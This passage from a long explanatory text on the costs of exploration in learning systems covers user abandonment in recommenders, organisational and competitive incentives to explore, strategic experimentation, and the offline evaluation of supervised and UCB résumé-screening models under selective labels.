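This changes the break-even calculation. Suppose $p$ is 10% and half of all unfamiliar films fall below a user's threshold. Each trial then has a 5% chance of losing the user, and only 36% of users remain after 20 trials. A longer horizon normally makes the loss from a trial easier to recover, but here the loss grows too, because a user with more evenings left is worth more. A trial is therefore worthwhile only if it improves later recommendations by more than about 5%, whether the user has 50 evenings left or 500.

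Bastani, Harsha and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the options before exploring. From existing customers' preferences, they estimate the probability $C_i$ that a new customer would tolerate product $i$. They then choose the set of products $S$ that solves

$$\max_{S}\sum_{i\in S}C_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert\leq\gamma\ \text{ for all } i,j\in S,$$

where $V_i$ holds the product's features and $\gamma$ limits how different any two products in the set can be. An ordinary bandit rule then chooses only from this set. A larger $\gamma$ makes it more likely that the set includes the customer's favourite, but also more likely that exploring drives the customer away. In a simplified case with $d$ features and tolerance threshold $\rho$, the best value is $1-\rho\sqrt{d}$. With four features, that is 0.8 for easy-going customers with a threshold of 0.1, and 0.2 for demanding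 ones with a threshold of 0.4.

They simulated 1,000 users on a model fitted to MovieLens ratings, with 200 films and up to 100 recommendations each. At $p=1\%$, the restriction made little difference. At 10%, users stayed 1.8 times as long as with unrestricted Thompson sampling or the greedy rule, and at 100% they stayed 2.3 times as long. In simulations with artificial data, updating the restricted set often made users leave sooner, because the updates responded to noise in the feedback.

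The size of the benefit depends on how readily real users leave, which the MovieLens data don't measure directly. The team assumed that the 15% of users with the fewest ratings had left out of dissatisfaction. But their average rating was 3.56, only slightly below the 3.67 for everyone else, and some may simply have lost interest in rating films. The claim that no rule can succeed with everyone also no longer holds if customers come back soon enough, which in the model means within about 10 decisions when the horizon is 100.

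The restriction may keep people with unusual tastes from ever seeing the product they would like best. When they leave, the platform can tell from its records only that they disliked popular products. Schmit and Johari (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, study a simpler version of the problem, in which the platform learns how much of one thing, such as marketing email, each user will tolerate.

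### Mixing exploration into a list

A poor recommendation does less harm when it appears beside good ones. Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. A panel of five recommendations changed with each person's shortlist. The team tested six versions of the panel, with zero to five exploratory films. They picked these films at random to measure the most harm exploration could do.

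According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, an account by the research team, one or two exploratory films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations, but ratings fell significantly beyond a fairly sharp threshold. People also interacted much less with the panel, so the extra exploration produced less data for learning. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) reports that the damage was significant when exploratory films made up more than 60% of the list, or at least four films out of five.

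This result is encouraging for a team that can reserve a slot or two, but it doesn't prove that doing so is harmless. With 600 people split evenly among six versions, a comparison of two groups would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Each person also used the service only once, so the study can't show whether they would have returned. The result also doesn't apply to a system that shows one option at a time, such as a checkout page or an email with a single offer, because the exploratory option is then all the customer gets.

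The threshold may also vary from user to user. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines exploration saturation as the point beyond which more exploration no longer helps a particular user and may reduce engagement. A limit that suits the average user could therefore be too high or too low for others.

### Choosing a limit

Each limit protects something different, and each prevents the team from discovering certain mistakes.

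| Limit | What it protects | What the team may never discover |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | The total, if the share is small | Small differences, and problems in groups with few visitors |
| Floor on total reward | The organisation's revenue | Good options whose worst case is too uncertain to allow a trial |
| Reserved slots | Each user's access to familiar options | How an item would do in the best position or on its own |
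| Options restricted in advance | Users with common tastes | Products that suit people with unusual tastes |
| Exclusion of high-stakes cases | The people whom a mistake would hurt most | The incumbent's own mistakes in those cases |
| Stopping rule | Against a long run of losses from one option | Good options that start badly, and benefits that appear late |

Excluding high-stakes cases from exploration is the most important limit for avoiding serious harm, but it can preserve a bad policy. In the warfarin data, the greedy rule never chose the high dose for any patient, and a ban on experiments with these patients would have left that error in place. A team can still study excluded cases by other means, such as expert review or small trials with consent.

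A stopping rule can't take effect until results arrive, so the team should also keep the challenger's share of traffic small enough to limit the loss during the delay. The team should set the stopping point before the test begins, because a tight stop-loss already drops many good challengers, and a manager who reacts to every bad day would drop even more.

Once the team has chosen the limits, it should repeat the break-even calculation, because the limits may make the test no longer worthwhile. At 50 customers a day, a 2% share is one customer a day, so the 145-customer test would take 145 days. If the shop will replace its checkout system in 60 days, the test can only lose sales. The team should then find a safer way to show the challenger to more people, or not run the test.

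### Who pays and who benefits

Exploration often burdens one person to benefit another. Random tax audits, for example, inconvenience people who owe no additional tax, mainly to improve an estimate for the whole population.

The argument for exploring on today's users is that they benefit from what the system learned from earlier ones, and that never exploring also harms users when the system locks in to a worse option. If the team selects people at random, everyone faces the same small chance of a poor result, and most would probably accept that chance in return for a better service.

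That argument is weaker when the people who bear the losses from exploring aren't the people who benefit. Someone who visits a site only once gains nothing from what the system learns from that visit. The losses can also fall unevenly, because rules such as UCB explore most where data is scarce. Members of a small group with few records may therefore get more than their share of experiments. Adding up rewards also allows many trivial gains to outweigh a serious injury to one person, which few people would accept.

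Consent would answer part of the objection, but recommendation services often hide exploratory items among the others. Kim tested whether hiding them works better by having 94 online workers choose films using both an ordinary mixed list and a design that put exploratory films in a separate, labelled list. Participants gave more feedback on exploratory films in the separate list, and rated that design higher for trust and satisfaction. One session with paid participants can't show that the effect would last, but it weakens the claim that exploratory items must be hidden.

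When exploring risks only small, reversible harm, the case for it is strong if users know about it and the team spreads the burden fairly. Where a mistake could cause serious harm, benefiting many future users isn't enough to justify exploring, and the person at risk should be able to refuse. In both cases, enough decisions must remain for the expected gain to later users to make up for what present users lose. Returning users are the easiest to ask because they may benefit from the lesson themselves, but a platform also loses the most by driving them away.

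## Account for managers and rivals with different horizons

The person who bears the loss from exploration may also be a colleague of the person who benefits. A system can run for three years while its manager changes every year, so the manager who accepts the loss from a test may have changed jobs before the gain arrives. A rival can shorten the horizon further by taking customers away while the system is still learning.

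March (1991) argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that organisations tend towards exploitation because they learn from experience. March uses "exploration" broadly, to include search, experiment and risk-taking. The returns from exploration are less certain and come later than those from refining what already works, and they often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that explored. Exploitation gives quick, clear feedback, and each improvement in a familiar activity makes it more rewarding to repeat. An organisation that has become very good at an inferior method may therefore never think a better one worth trying.

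### March's model

March simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts about the outside world, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each person starts with random beliefs about some facts and no opinion on others. The organisation has a code of shared rules and accepted wisdom, which starts blank. In each period, people adopt the beliefs in the code with some probability, and the code moves towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs match more of the facts than the code does. March ran each version 80 times.

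The organisation ended up knowing most when its code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it. Fast adopters are better informed at first, but the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. In a mixed group, the fast learners gained most of the knowledge even though the slow learners contributed most of the improvement. March notes that nobody has an obvious reason to choose to learn slowly.

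Staff turnover had a similar effect. When each fact had a 2% chance of changing each period and nobody left, everyone eventually agreed with the code, which then stopped adapting and became no more accurate than chance. Replacing about 10% of people each period prevented this. The recruits knew less than the people they replaced, but some of their disagreements with the code were correct. Changing managers can therefore help an organisation by bringing in new ideas, even though it shortens each manager's horizon.

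The model has no customers or revenue, so it can't show how much exploration is worth paying for. The checkout page can.

### Three managers and one checkout page

Suppose a small shop has 2,000 customers a year and will keep its checkout system for three years, with a different manager each year. The system will make 6,000 decisions, but each manager answers for at most 2,000 of them, or 1,500 if a test takes three months to start. The incumbent and challenger pages are the same as before, with expected conversion rates of 5.0% and 4.5%.

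A test breaks even at a horizon of about 1,900 decisions, so it is clearly worthwhile for the shop, barely worthwhile for a manager with 2,000 decisions left, and not worthwhile for one with 1,500. The table shows the expected change in sales if the first manager runs a test and later managers keep whichever page does better in it.

| Test by the first manager | First manager | Second manager | Third manager | Shop |
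|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 customers, from the first day | +0.06 | +0.94 | +0.94 | +1.9 |
| 500 customers, from the first day | −0.88 | +2.16 | +2.16 | +3.4 |
| 160 customers, after three months | −0.17 | +0.94 | +0.94 | +1.7 |
| 500 customers, after three months | −1.42 | +2.16 | +2.16 | +2.9 |

A test of about 500 customers is best for the shop, but the first manager loses nearly one sale from it while each successor gains more than two. The best test for the first manager has 160 customers and adds 0.06 sales to a year that should produce about 100, a gain that even a few minutes of extra work would outweigh.

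The 500-customer test also has a 75% chance of leaving the incumbent in place, in which case the manager has lost sales without gaining a new page. If every manager needs three months to get started, all three will sensibly decide against testing, and the shop will never find out whether the challenger was better.

### Learning traps

Short horizons can distort learning even when learning doesn't reduce sales. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2020) studies a series of people who each choose one source of information and pass on what they learn. Its main example is scientific research, but Liang and Mu note that the people could equally be successive managers who care only about profits during their own tenure.

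In a version of their simplest example, a company wants to measure demand. A survey gives an unbiased but noisy reading. A data feed responds three times as strongly to demand and has the same noise, but it has a constant error of unknown size. The company can calibrate the feed to measure that error, but the calibration provides no information about demand.

Suppose the variance of the feed's unknown error is 20 times that of the noise. One reading from the feed is then worth only 0.43 surveys, and calibration alone is worth nothing, so a manager who can take just one measurement will choose the survey. The survey provides no information about the feed's error, so every later manager faces the same choice and also picks the survey. But one calibration followed by one reading is worth 4.6 surveys. In the long run, the company would learn about demand 2.25 times as fast by alternating calibrations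 and readings as by repeating the survey.

Liang and Mu call this a learning trap, in which a community keeps using an inferior source because the better one helps only after an investment that nobody will stay long enough to benefit from. In this example, the trap exists whenever the error variance is more than eight times the noise variance. There is no trap if learning about demand from any source also reveals the errors in the others.

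*All Substitution Is Local* (2026) explains geometrically how a source of information can have little immediate value because none of its possible results would yet move beliefs across the boundary where the best decision changes. In the checkout example, no single purchase can change the choice of page, so a manager who valued each trial separately would never begin.

### Learning about one option while using another

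Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, consider a decision-maker who can study one project while using another. They prove that a long-lived decision-maker eventually uses the best project if at least some attention can go to the project not in use. In an ordinary bandit problem, even the best policy can permanently abandon the better option. The guarantee may fail for a series of short-lived decision-makers, because each may study only what could bring benefits during their own term. Lizzeri and colleagues identify this failure as Liang and Mu's learning trap.

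Suppose a safe method earns 10 a year, while a new one earns an average of 15 a year if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If the new method works, successes arrive at random, about once a year, and the first one proves that it works. The company has a constant chance of closing and expects to last one year. If it can learn only by using the new method, it should use that method while the chance that it works is above 50%, even though the safe method has higher expected earnings until that chance reaches 67%. Once the chance falls below 50%, the company gives up and may never learn that the new method would have worked. If the company can study the new method separately, it can keep earning 10 a year from the safe one and switch only when the new method looks better.

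Separating learning from use is most valuable at intermediate discount rates, and so is especially useful in the medium run. This is because a very patient company loses little by learning through use, and a very impatient one has no time to benefit from what it learns. However, the company is guaranteed only to find the best project eventually, not within a set time. For a checkout page, the separation can only be partial, because paid testers can show whether people understand the page but not how many real customers would buy.

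### Rivals that learn only from their own users

Competition may give a company an even shorter horizon than its managers have. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that face the same bandit problem and compete on quality. Users arrive one at a time and choose a firm, which then chooses an option for them. Each firm sees results only from its own users and must choose its learning rule in advance. Unlike in the disengagement problem in the previous section, a user who leaves supplies data to a rival.

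In the theoretical version, users know both firms' rules but not their past results, and always choose the firm with the higher expected quality. The greedy rule is then the best choice for both firms. If one firm explores, its expected quality for the next user drops slightly below its rival's, and that user goes to the rival. The exploring firm gets no new data to improve with, and loses every later user for the same reason.

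In the simulations, users instead choose the firm with the better average result among its last 100 users. The firms have ten options. Each firm first serves some users without competition, and then the firms compete for 2,000 users. Aridor and colleagues compared the greedy rule, epsilon-greedy with 5% exploration, and Thompson sampling on three kinds of problem, with 1,000 random versions of each.

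Without competition, Thompson sampling was the best of the three in the long run. With competition, the result depended on how bad the worst options were. When success rates tended to be very high or very low, Thompson sampling won only 31% of users against the greedy rule if each firm began with 20 uncontested users, but 72% if each began with 250. When one option succeeded 70% of the time and the other nine succeeded 50% of the time, exploring sacrificed little reward, and Thompson sampling won between 62% and 68% of users regardless of how many uncontested users each firm began with.

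Early losses were hard to reverse. In the first kind of problem, when each firm had 20 uncontested users, all remaining users chose the same firm after an average of 68 of the 2,000 had arrived. Aridor and colleagues call this a death spiral, in which a firm with fewer users learns more slowly and so attracts even fewer.

Competition is weaker if some users choose without comparing the firms. The table shows Thompson sampling's share against the greedy rule on the first kind of problem, again with 20 uncontested users for each firm.

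| Users so far | Everyone chooses the better-rated firm | One in ten chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 76% |

The random users let the exploring firm keep learning, but it was still behind after 2,000 users. A firm that must show results by then would do better with the greedy rule, even though exploration is better over a longer horizon.

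A head start changes the incentives most. When one firm served 200 users before its rival entered, its best choice was Thompson sampling, because it could explore without losing users. A greedy entrant then got 12% of the users who arrived after it did, compared with 69% when both firms started together. Aridor and colleagues also tested the first firm's advantages separately. The entrant's share was 34% when the first firm kept only its reputation and 15% when it kept only its data, so the data mattered more.

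Aridor and colleagues describe the pattern as an inverted U: firms have the strongest incentive to adopt good exploration methods when competition is moderate. The evidence is weaker for monopoly, where they assume that users have nowhere else to go and that the firm chooses the greedy rule because it is cheaper to run. A monopolist that earned more by serving users better would have good reason to explore. The model also leaves out prices, which a firm might cut to compensate users for poor early service.

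Other models of competition disagree about its effect. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (2019) proves that when one player's gain is the other's loss, two players explore less than a single player would, both with discounting and over a long finite horizon. But March points out that when only first place matters and there are many competitors, an unusually good result is worth more than a good average. Suppose a company's expected performance is 0.3 standard deviations below its rivals' but its results vary 50% more. It has a 43% chance of beating a single rival, but its chance of beating all of ten rivals is about 13%, compared with 9% if it were just like them.

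March's contest happens once, whereas the firms that Aridor and colleagues study need users to keep learning. A product team is usually closer to the position of those firms, so it should try to explore before a rival arrives, or with customers who aren't comparing the two services.

### When others can see the results

Firms can also explore too little because they learn from each other's tests. Bolton and Harris began the economic study of this problem in 1999. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analyse a version in which the first success arrives after a random time and proves that the new option works. Each firm prefers that the other pay for the testing, even though they don't compete for customers.

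Suppose two firms each face the choice described earlier, between a safe method that earns 10 a year and a new one that earns 15 if it works. They see each other's results, and each month without a success makes both more doubtful. Once they believe the new method has only a 45% chance of working, using it costs a firm $10-0.45\times15=3.25$ a year in expected earnings. Successes arrive at an expected rate of 0.45 a year, and the first would raise each firm's earnings by 5 a year for an expected one year. The test is therefore worth 2.25 a year to the firm that runs it and another 2.25 to the firm that watches. The total of 4.5 exceeds the cost, but neither firm will run the test, because its own gain is less than 3.25.

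Testing should stop when its cost equals its benefit. A firm that counts only its own gain stops when the chance falls to 50%, the solution to $10-15p=5p$. Two firms maximising their combined earnings would both keep testing until it fell to 40%, the solution to $10-15p=10p$.

Free-riding also slows testing when the chance is above 50%. If one firm will test anyway, the other can use the safe method and wait for the results. Keller and colleagues prove that the firms can't all follow simple cutoffs in equilibrium, and that there is exactly one equilibrium in which they behave alike. With these numbers, both firms test full time only while the chance is above about 63%. At 60%, each spends about 38% of its time testing, and at 55% only about 6%. As the chance approaches 50%, testing slows so much that the firms never quite reach the point of stopping.

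These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the firms base their decisions only on the current chance of success, so neither can punish the other for having tested too little. Hörner, Klein and Rady, in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, prove that efficient equilibria exist without that restriction if payoffs include continuous random variation, as in Bolton and Harris's model. The second is that one success settles the question. When a success is only partial evidence, Keller and Rady, in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, find an encouragement effect, in which a firm tests more than it would alone because a good result may persuade others to test too.

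### Remedies

A company can bring its managers' incentives closer to its own interests by judging them over a longer period, paying for tests from a separate budget, or crediting them for information that their successors use. The table shows which test starting on the first day would be best for the shop's first manager under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Customers in the test | Expected gain for the shop |
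|---|---|---|
| Judged on one year's sales | 160 | 1.9 sales |
| Judged on two years' sales | 350 | 3.3 sales |
| Judged on one year's sales, with the expected loss from the test repaid from a separate budget | 610 | 3.3 sales |
| Credited with the gains in all three years | 490 | 3.4 sales |

The second year makes most of the difference, so the evaluation period doesn't have to match the system's whole life. Liang and Mu also prove that learning traps disappear if each person can take enough measurements from different sources. Two are enough with the demand survey and the data feed, but in general the number depends on the problem. Traps can still occur if each person only gets more precise measurements from one source.

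When trials are costly, a series of people can abandon the better option even if each of them has a long period and makes many choices. Banihashem and colleagues, whose earlier result shows this, add that someone who thinks ahead only within short bursts of activity can be treated as a new person in each burst. By the same reasoning, keeping a manager for three years achieves little if the company judges that manager afresh every quarter.

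With a separate budget, the manager no longer bears the loss from the test but still wants customers left afterward to benefit from what it shows, so the manager chooses a test only slightly larger than the shop would. Liang and Mu's proof supports a related policy: a central body pays for accurate information about the errors in the best sources and gives it to everyone. In the demand example, one study of the data feed's error would end the trap. The hardest part may be for the central body to know which source is worth studying.

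Giving managers credit for information is the most exact remedy in principle, but also the easiest to get wrong. The 500-customer test is worth an expected 4.3 sales to the two later managers. The test leads to a new page only a quarter of the time, so if the company pays only when it does, it must pay about 17 sales' worth to give the same incentive. The manager then has a strong reason to declare a weak challenger the winner. Paying for every properly run test avoids this problem, provided that someone else first checks that the test meets the break-even condition.

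Sharing data helps managers in the same company, because a successor who inherits full records can continue a test instead of starting again. The case for sharing between companies is weaker. Aridor and colleagues' simulations suggest that removing the first firm's data advantage would help an entrant, but the simulations did not include a rule requiring firms to share data. Such a rule could encourage free-riding, since a firm would have less reason to pay for tests whose results its rivals could use. Companies that share results should therefore share the cost of the tests.

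The evidence for these remedies comes from proofs, simulations and calculations, not from comparing companies that adopted them with companies that didn't. Liang and Mu note that science already uses similar arrangements, such as public funding for basic research and tenure decisions based on several papers, but they don't measure the effects. Longer evaluation periods and centrally funded information have the strongest theoretical support. A company could try longer evaluation periods first, since they require no new budget and no estimate of what each test was worth.

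## Estimate medium-run results from past records

Before a company changes how its system explores, it can estimate how a different rule would have done on cases it has already handled. Li and colleagues did this for the résumé-screening problem mentioned earlier, using 16 months of applications to a large US company. Their paper first circulated in 2020 and was published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. They knew from theory that an exploring rule would win in the long run, but they wanted to know how it would do over a period that an employer might plan for.

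The company, a Fortune 500 firm, was hiring analysts and data scientists. Its recruiters never meet the applicants, and reject about 95% of them after reading their résumés. Interviews take skilled employees away from other work, and nine in ten don't lead to a hire. Li and colleagues therefore judge a screening rule by its hiring yield, the share of applicants it selects for interviews who would receive and accept a job offer.

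They trained their models on the 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, of whom 2,617 got an interview. They then compared screening rules on the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, of whom 2,275 got an interview.

One model used supervised learning, which means fitting a formula to past examples with known outcomes. It predicted each applicant's chance of being hired after an interview from 106 features of the application, and selected the applicants with the highest predictions. It was a greedy rule that kept learning from the people it selected. The other model added a UCB bonus to the same kind of prediction:

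$$\text{score}(x)=\hat p(x)+1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^{\top}V^{-1}(x-\bar x)} .$$

Here $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted chance of a hire for an applicant with features $x$, $\bar x$ is the average of those features in the training data, and $V$ summarises how widely those data vary, much like the coverage matrix described earlier. Applicants with unusual backgrounds get a larger bonus. The weight of 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval.

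Li and colleagues retrained both models after every 100 applicants, or about 400 times. Each model had to select as many people as the recruiters had interviewed in the same month. The initial supervised model had plenty left to learn, since it ranked a successful interviewee above an unsuccessful one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Selective labels

The company never found out how the applicants it rejected would have done in an interview. This is the problem of selective labels, in which records contain outcomes only for the cases selected by earlier decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge's decision leaves a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have failed to appear in court, one of the outcomes a risk score is supposed to predict.

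Some hiring software avoids the problem by predicting the recruiters' decisions, or by treating everyone they rejected as a failure. Both methods build the recruiters' mistakes into the definition of a good applicant, so Li and colleagues used neither. They trained only on people who had been interviewed, and estimated yields in three ways that rely on different assumptions.

The simplest method Li and colleagues used was to compare two rankings of the 2,275 interviewees, whose outcomes are known. One ranking came from the supervised model. The other came from a recruiter score, which represented recruiters' preferences by estimating how likely they were to interview someone with each résumé. The company hired 16.7% of the people who were in the top half of only the supervised model's ranking, compared with 7.5% of those who were in the top half of only the recruiter score's ranking.

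The two models' choices were much closer to each other. The published percentages imply that they agreed on about 860 of the 1,140 people in each top half. Each model also chose about 280 people the other did not, and the company hired 23 of the supervised model's and 30 of UCB's. The difference of seven hires could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that exploration lowered the yield.

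This comparison needs no assumption about missing outcomes if the conclusion is only about interviewees. Extending the conclusion to all applicants requires assuming that the rankings work equally well among people the recruiters rejected. The comparison may also be unfair to the recruiters. If they had already removed the weakest applicants, their judgement would look useless among those who remained.

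### Inverse propensity weighting

Li and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to cover all applicants, as the designers of Greece's border-testing system did to evaluate other policies. The method gives more weight to outcomes that the recruiters' choices made unlikely to be recorded.

Let $I=1$ if recruiters interviewed an applicant and $I=0$ if they didn't. Let $Y=1$ if the company would hire the applicant after an interview, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that recruiters interview someone with résumé $x$. The quantity $IY/e(x)$ is known for every applicant, because it is zero for anyone who wasn't interviewed. Its average among people with résumé $x$ is

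$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{IY}{e(x)}\,\Big|\,x\right]=\frac{e(x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid I=1,x]}{e(x)}=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid I=1,x]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x].$$

Dividing by $e(x)$ cancels the chance of getting an interview. The last step requires that, among people with the same résumé, those who got interviews are on average no better or worse than those who didn't. If a model would select $n_M$ applicants, marked by $M_i=1$, its estimated yield is therefore

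$$\frac{1}{n_M}\sum_{i\,:\,M_i=1}\frac{I_iY_i}{e(x_i)} .$$

Suppose a model would select 35 applicants, but recruiters interviewed only three of them. Based on their résumés, Ana had a 20% chance of an interview, Ben 10% and Chloe 5%, so Ana represents five applicants, Ben ten and Chloe twenty. The estimated yield is 5/35, or 14%, if the company hired only Ana, and 20/35, or 57%, if it hired only Chloe. An unweighted average would be 33% in both cases.

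The example also shows that the method can be unstable. The effective sample size, a common measure of the information in weighted data, is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For these three people, it is $35^2/(5^2+10^2+20^2)$, or about 2.3. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) studies software that chooses exercises for students. It reports that when a new policy differs greatly from the one that produced the records, the effective sample size falls and different estimation methods disagree.

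The method assumes that recruiters had no useful information beyond what was in the records, and that everyone a model selected had some chance of an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate when these conditions hold, but only a range of possible results when decision-makers may have seen more than the records contain.

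Both conditions are plausible here. Recruiters generally saw standardised résumé information and not cover letters, though they saw some details that the models did not use. For example, they saw which university an applicant attended, while the models used only features such as the university's rank. None of the applicants the models selected had an estimated interview probability close to zero.

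The probabilities also have to be right. Li and colleagues trained their models on balanced samples, in which half the people had the outcome of interest. A team that does this must convert the resulting probabilities back before calculating weights from them. In a balanced sample, a true 5% chance of an interview looks like nearly 50%, which would give Chloe a weight of 2 instead of 20.

The table shows the resulting estimates. The recruiters' yield is the one the company actually observed.

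| Who selects | Hiring yield | Interviews needed per 100 hires | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 1,000 | 9.4% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 313 | 4.2% |
| UCB model | 27% | 370 | 24.3% |

Both models appear far better than the recruiters. The number of interviews is the more realistic measure of the benefit, since a company with a fixed number of vacancies would not triple its hiring just because its interviewees were better.

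The demographic shares don't depend on the weighting, since the company recorded demographics for nearly all applicants. About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The supervised model selected few of them, while UCB selected them at nearly twice their share of the pool, partly because unusual combinations of features received larger bonuses. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of those selected by UCB fell to 14%, and UCB's estimated yield fell slightly.

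### Lenient and strict screeners

The third method tests whether recruiters were using information that the records lack. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and the screener at the 75th percentile of generosity had a pass rate 50% higher than the one at the 25th.

Suppose a strict screener and a lenient one each get 1,000 applicants. The strict screener interviews 40, and the company hires 4 of them. The lenient screener interviews 60, and the company hires 5. Because the two groups of applicants are alike on average, the 20 extra interviews lead to one extra hire, a yield of 5%, compared with 10% for the strict screener's interviews. In this example, then, screeners rank the better applicants higher, and the people they reject would probably do worse than those they interview.

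Li and colleagues found that applicants chosen by strict screeners were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, whether or not the analysis accounted for their résumés. This supports the assumption behind the weighting but does not prove it.

They then used the same comparison to estimate the yield from borderline applicants, those who would get an interview only from a lenient screener. They did this separately for applicants with high and low scores from each model.

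| Borderline applicants | Hiring yield | Standard error | Black or Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low supervised score | 5.6% | 1.3 points | 13.9% |
| High supervised score | 8.5% | 2.3 points | 4.5% |
| Low UCB score | 6.3% | 1.2 points | 6.9% |
| High UCB score | 8.5% | 2.6 points | 9.8% |

For both models, high scorers did better than low scorers. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that following either model in borderline cases would raise the yield. But the gaps of 2.9 and 2.2 points are each about as large as their standard errors, so this evidence is weak. The demographic difference between high and low scorers on the supervised model is much clearer.

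These estimates rely on random assignment. They also assume that screeners affect hiring only by deciding whom to interview, and that lenient screeners would interview everyone strict screeners would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses how a weaker version of this last condition can fail when decision-makers interpret evidence differently. To check for this, Li and colleagues predicted each applicant's chance of getting an interview from a lenient screener and from a strict one. The two predictions had a correlation of 0.69, so the screeners' preferences were similar but not identical. Even if all the assumptions hold, the method covers only borderline applicants, while either model would also replace many of the recruiters' decisions about other applicants.

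### What the five-point gap means

Taken at face value, yields of 32% for the supervised model and 27% for UCB mean that exploring lowers the yield by five percentage points. Over 2,275 interviews, the supervised model would produce 728 hires and UCB 614, or 114 fewer. UCB would need a five-point advantage to make up for this over another 16 months with the same number of interviews. With a one-point advantage, it would need about 11,400 interviews, or almost seven years at the same rate.

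The records show no such advantage emerging. The supervised model's estimated yield seemed to decline while UCB's stayed steadier, but the two never differed significantly. Li and colleagues describe them as essentially equal by the end, and found no sign that either model had learned during the 16 months. The caption of their graph complicates the calculation because it describes the yields as cumulative averages. If the cumulative averages ended up equal, there was almost no loss to make up, which is hard to reconcile with overall yields of 32% and 27%.

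Some of the gap may also be noise rather than a loss caused by exploration. If the company had interviewed everyone both models selected, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a five-point gap would be clear. But if the weighted records contain only as much information as 200 interviews for each model, the standard error is 4.6 points. The other two methods also don't support a gap this large, since UCB did slightly better among interviewees and the models tied among borderline applicants with high scores.

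The models' predictions also diverged, because each model trained on the results of its own selections. The yield gap combines this divergence with the effect of the bonus. To isolate the yield lost immediately to exploring, a team would have to compare UCB's choices in each round with those the same model would have made if the bonus were removed for that round only.

### Why replay understates learning

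UCB also had less chance to learn in this comparison than it would have had in live use. If a model selected someone whom recruiters had not interviewed, there was no outcome to add to its training data. The selection still counted towards the model's estimated yield, so the evaluation included the full loss in yield from exploring but only part of what UCB would have learned from it.

Li and colleagues give the example of theatre majors. Suppose UCB selects 50 of them to learn how well they do, but the recruiters interviewed only five. If those five are typical, the model's estimate will be right on average, but for a true yield of 10%, its standard error will be 13 percentage points instead of the 4 it would be with all 50 interviewed. The bonus for theatre majors therefore stays high, and the model keeps selecting them longer than it would in live use. If the recruiters had picked the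 best five for reasons not in the records, the model would also overestimate the rest.

Many results were probably missing. Recruiters interviewed 5.7% of applicants. If the people a model selected were three times as likely as average to get an interview, its 2,275 selections would add only about 390 outcomes to the 2,617 it started with. That alone could explain why neither model visibly learned. More results were probably missing for UCB than for the supervised model, because UCB favoured backgrounds that were rare among past interviewees.

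A similar problem arises even with ideal records. Li, Chu and colleagues introduced a method called replay in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page. In the basic version, a site first collects records by choosing articles at random. The team then gives the new rule each reader's features. If the rule picks the article that the reader saw, it gets the result and learns from it. Otherwise the team discards the record.

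With ten articles, only about one record in ten matches the rule's choice. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, point out that 20,000 records then cover only a rule's first 2,000 decisions. Such a short test favours simple rules that learn fast over those that learn slowly but do better in the end. Collecting more records doesn't help if the options keep changing, because a news story may be live for only a few hours and later records are about other stories. The rule therefore gets only about a tenth as many decisions on each story as it would in live use.

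To address this, Nicol and colleagues draw records at random, with repeats, until they have ten times as many, then run replay on the enlarged set. They repeat this many times and average the results. They also make small random changes to the features to keep the rule from overfitting to repeated records. This restores the length of the horizon, but it can't supply outcomes for kinds of cases missing from the original records, such as the theatre majors nobody interviewed.

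### When one group's quality rises

To see how the models would learn with complete feedback, Li and colleagues ran simulations in which they assigned an outcome to every applicant, including those the recruiters had rejected. They kept the real résumés but made one racial or ethnic group's yield rise steadily during 2018, from its true average to 100% by year's end, while holding the other groups' yields constant. They then scored the same applicants from early 2019 with each model as it stood at different points in 2018, so that any change in the selections came from what the model had learned.

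When the rising group was Black applicants, UCB detected the change much sooner than the supervised model. At first it selected more of them because of the bonus, even though its predictions for them were still low, and their results then raised those predictions. For a while it selected fewer Black applicants than its predictions alone would have justified, because it was still exploring other groups. By the end of the year it selected Black applicants almost exclusively. The supervised model made the same shift later, because it had selected so few Black applicants that it had little evidence of the change.

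UCB's lead was smaller when Hispanic applicants improved, because the supervised model selected more of them to begin with. When White or Asian applicants improved, the supervised model detected the change quickly. Li and colleagues also simulated falling yields. UCB soon lowered its predictions for Black and Hispanic applicants, but it kept selecting a few of them to test those predictions, and this exploration continued to reduce its yield.

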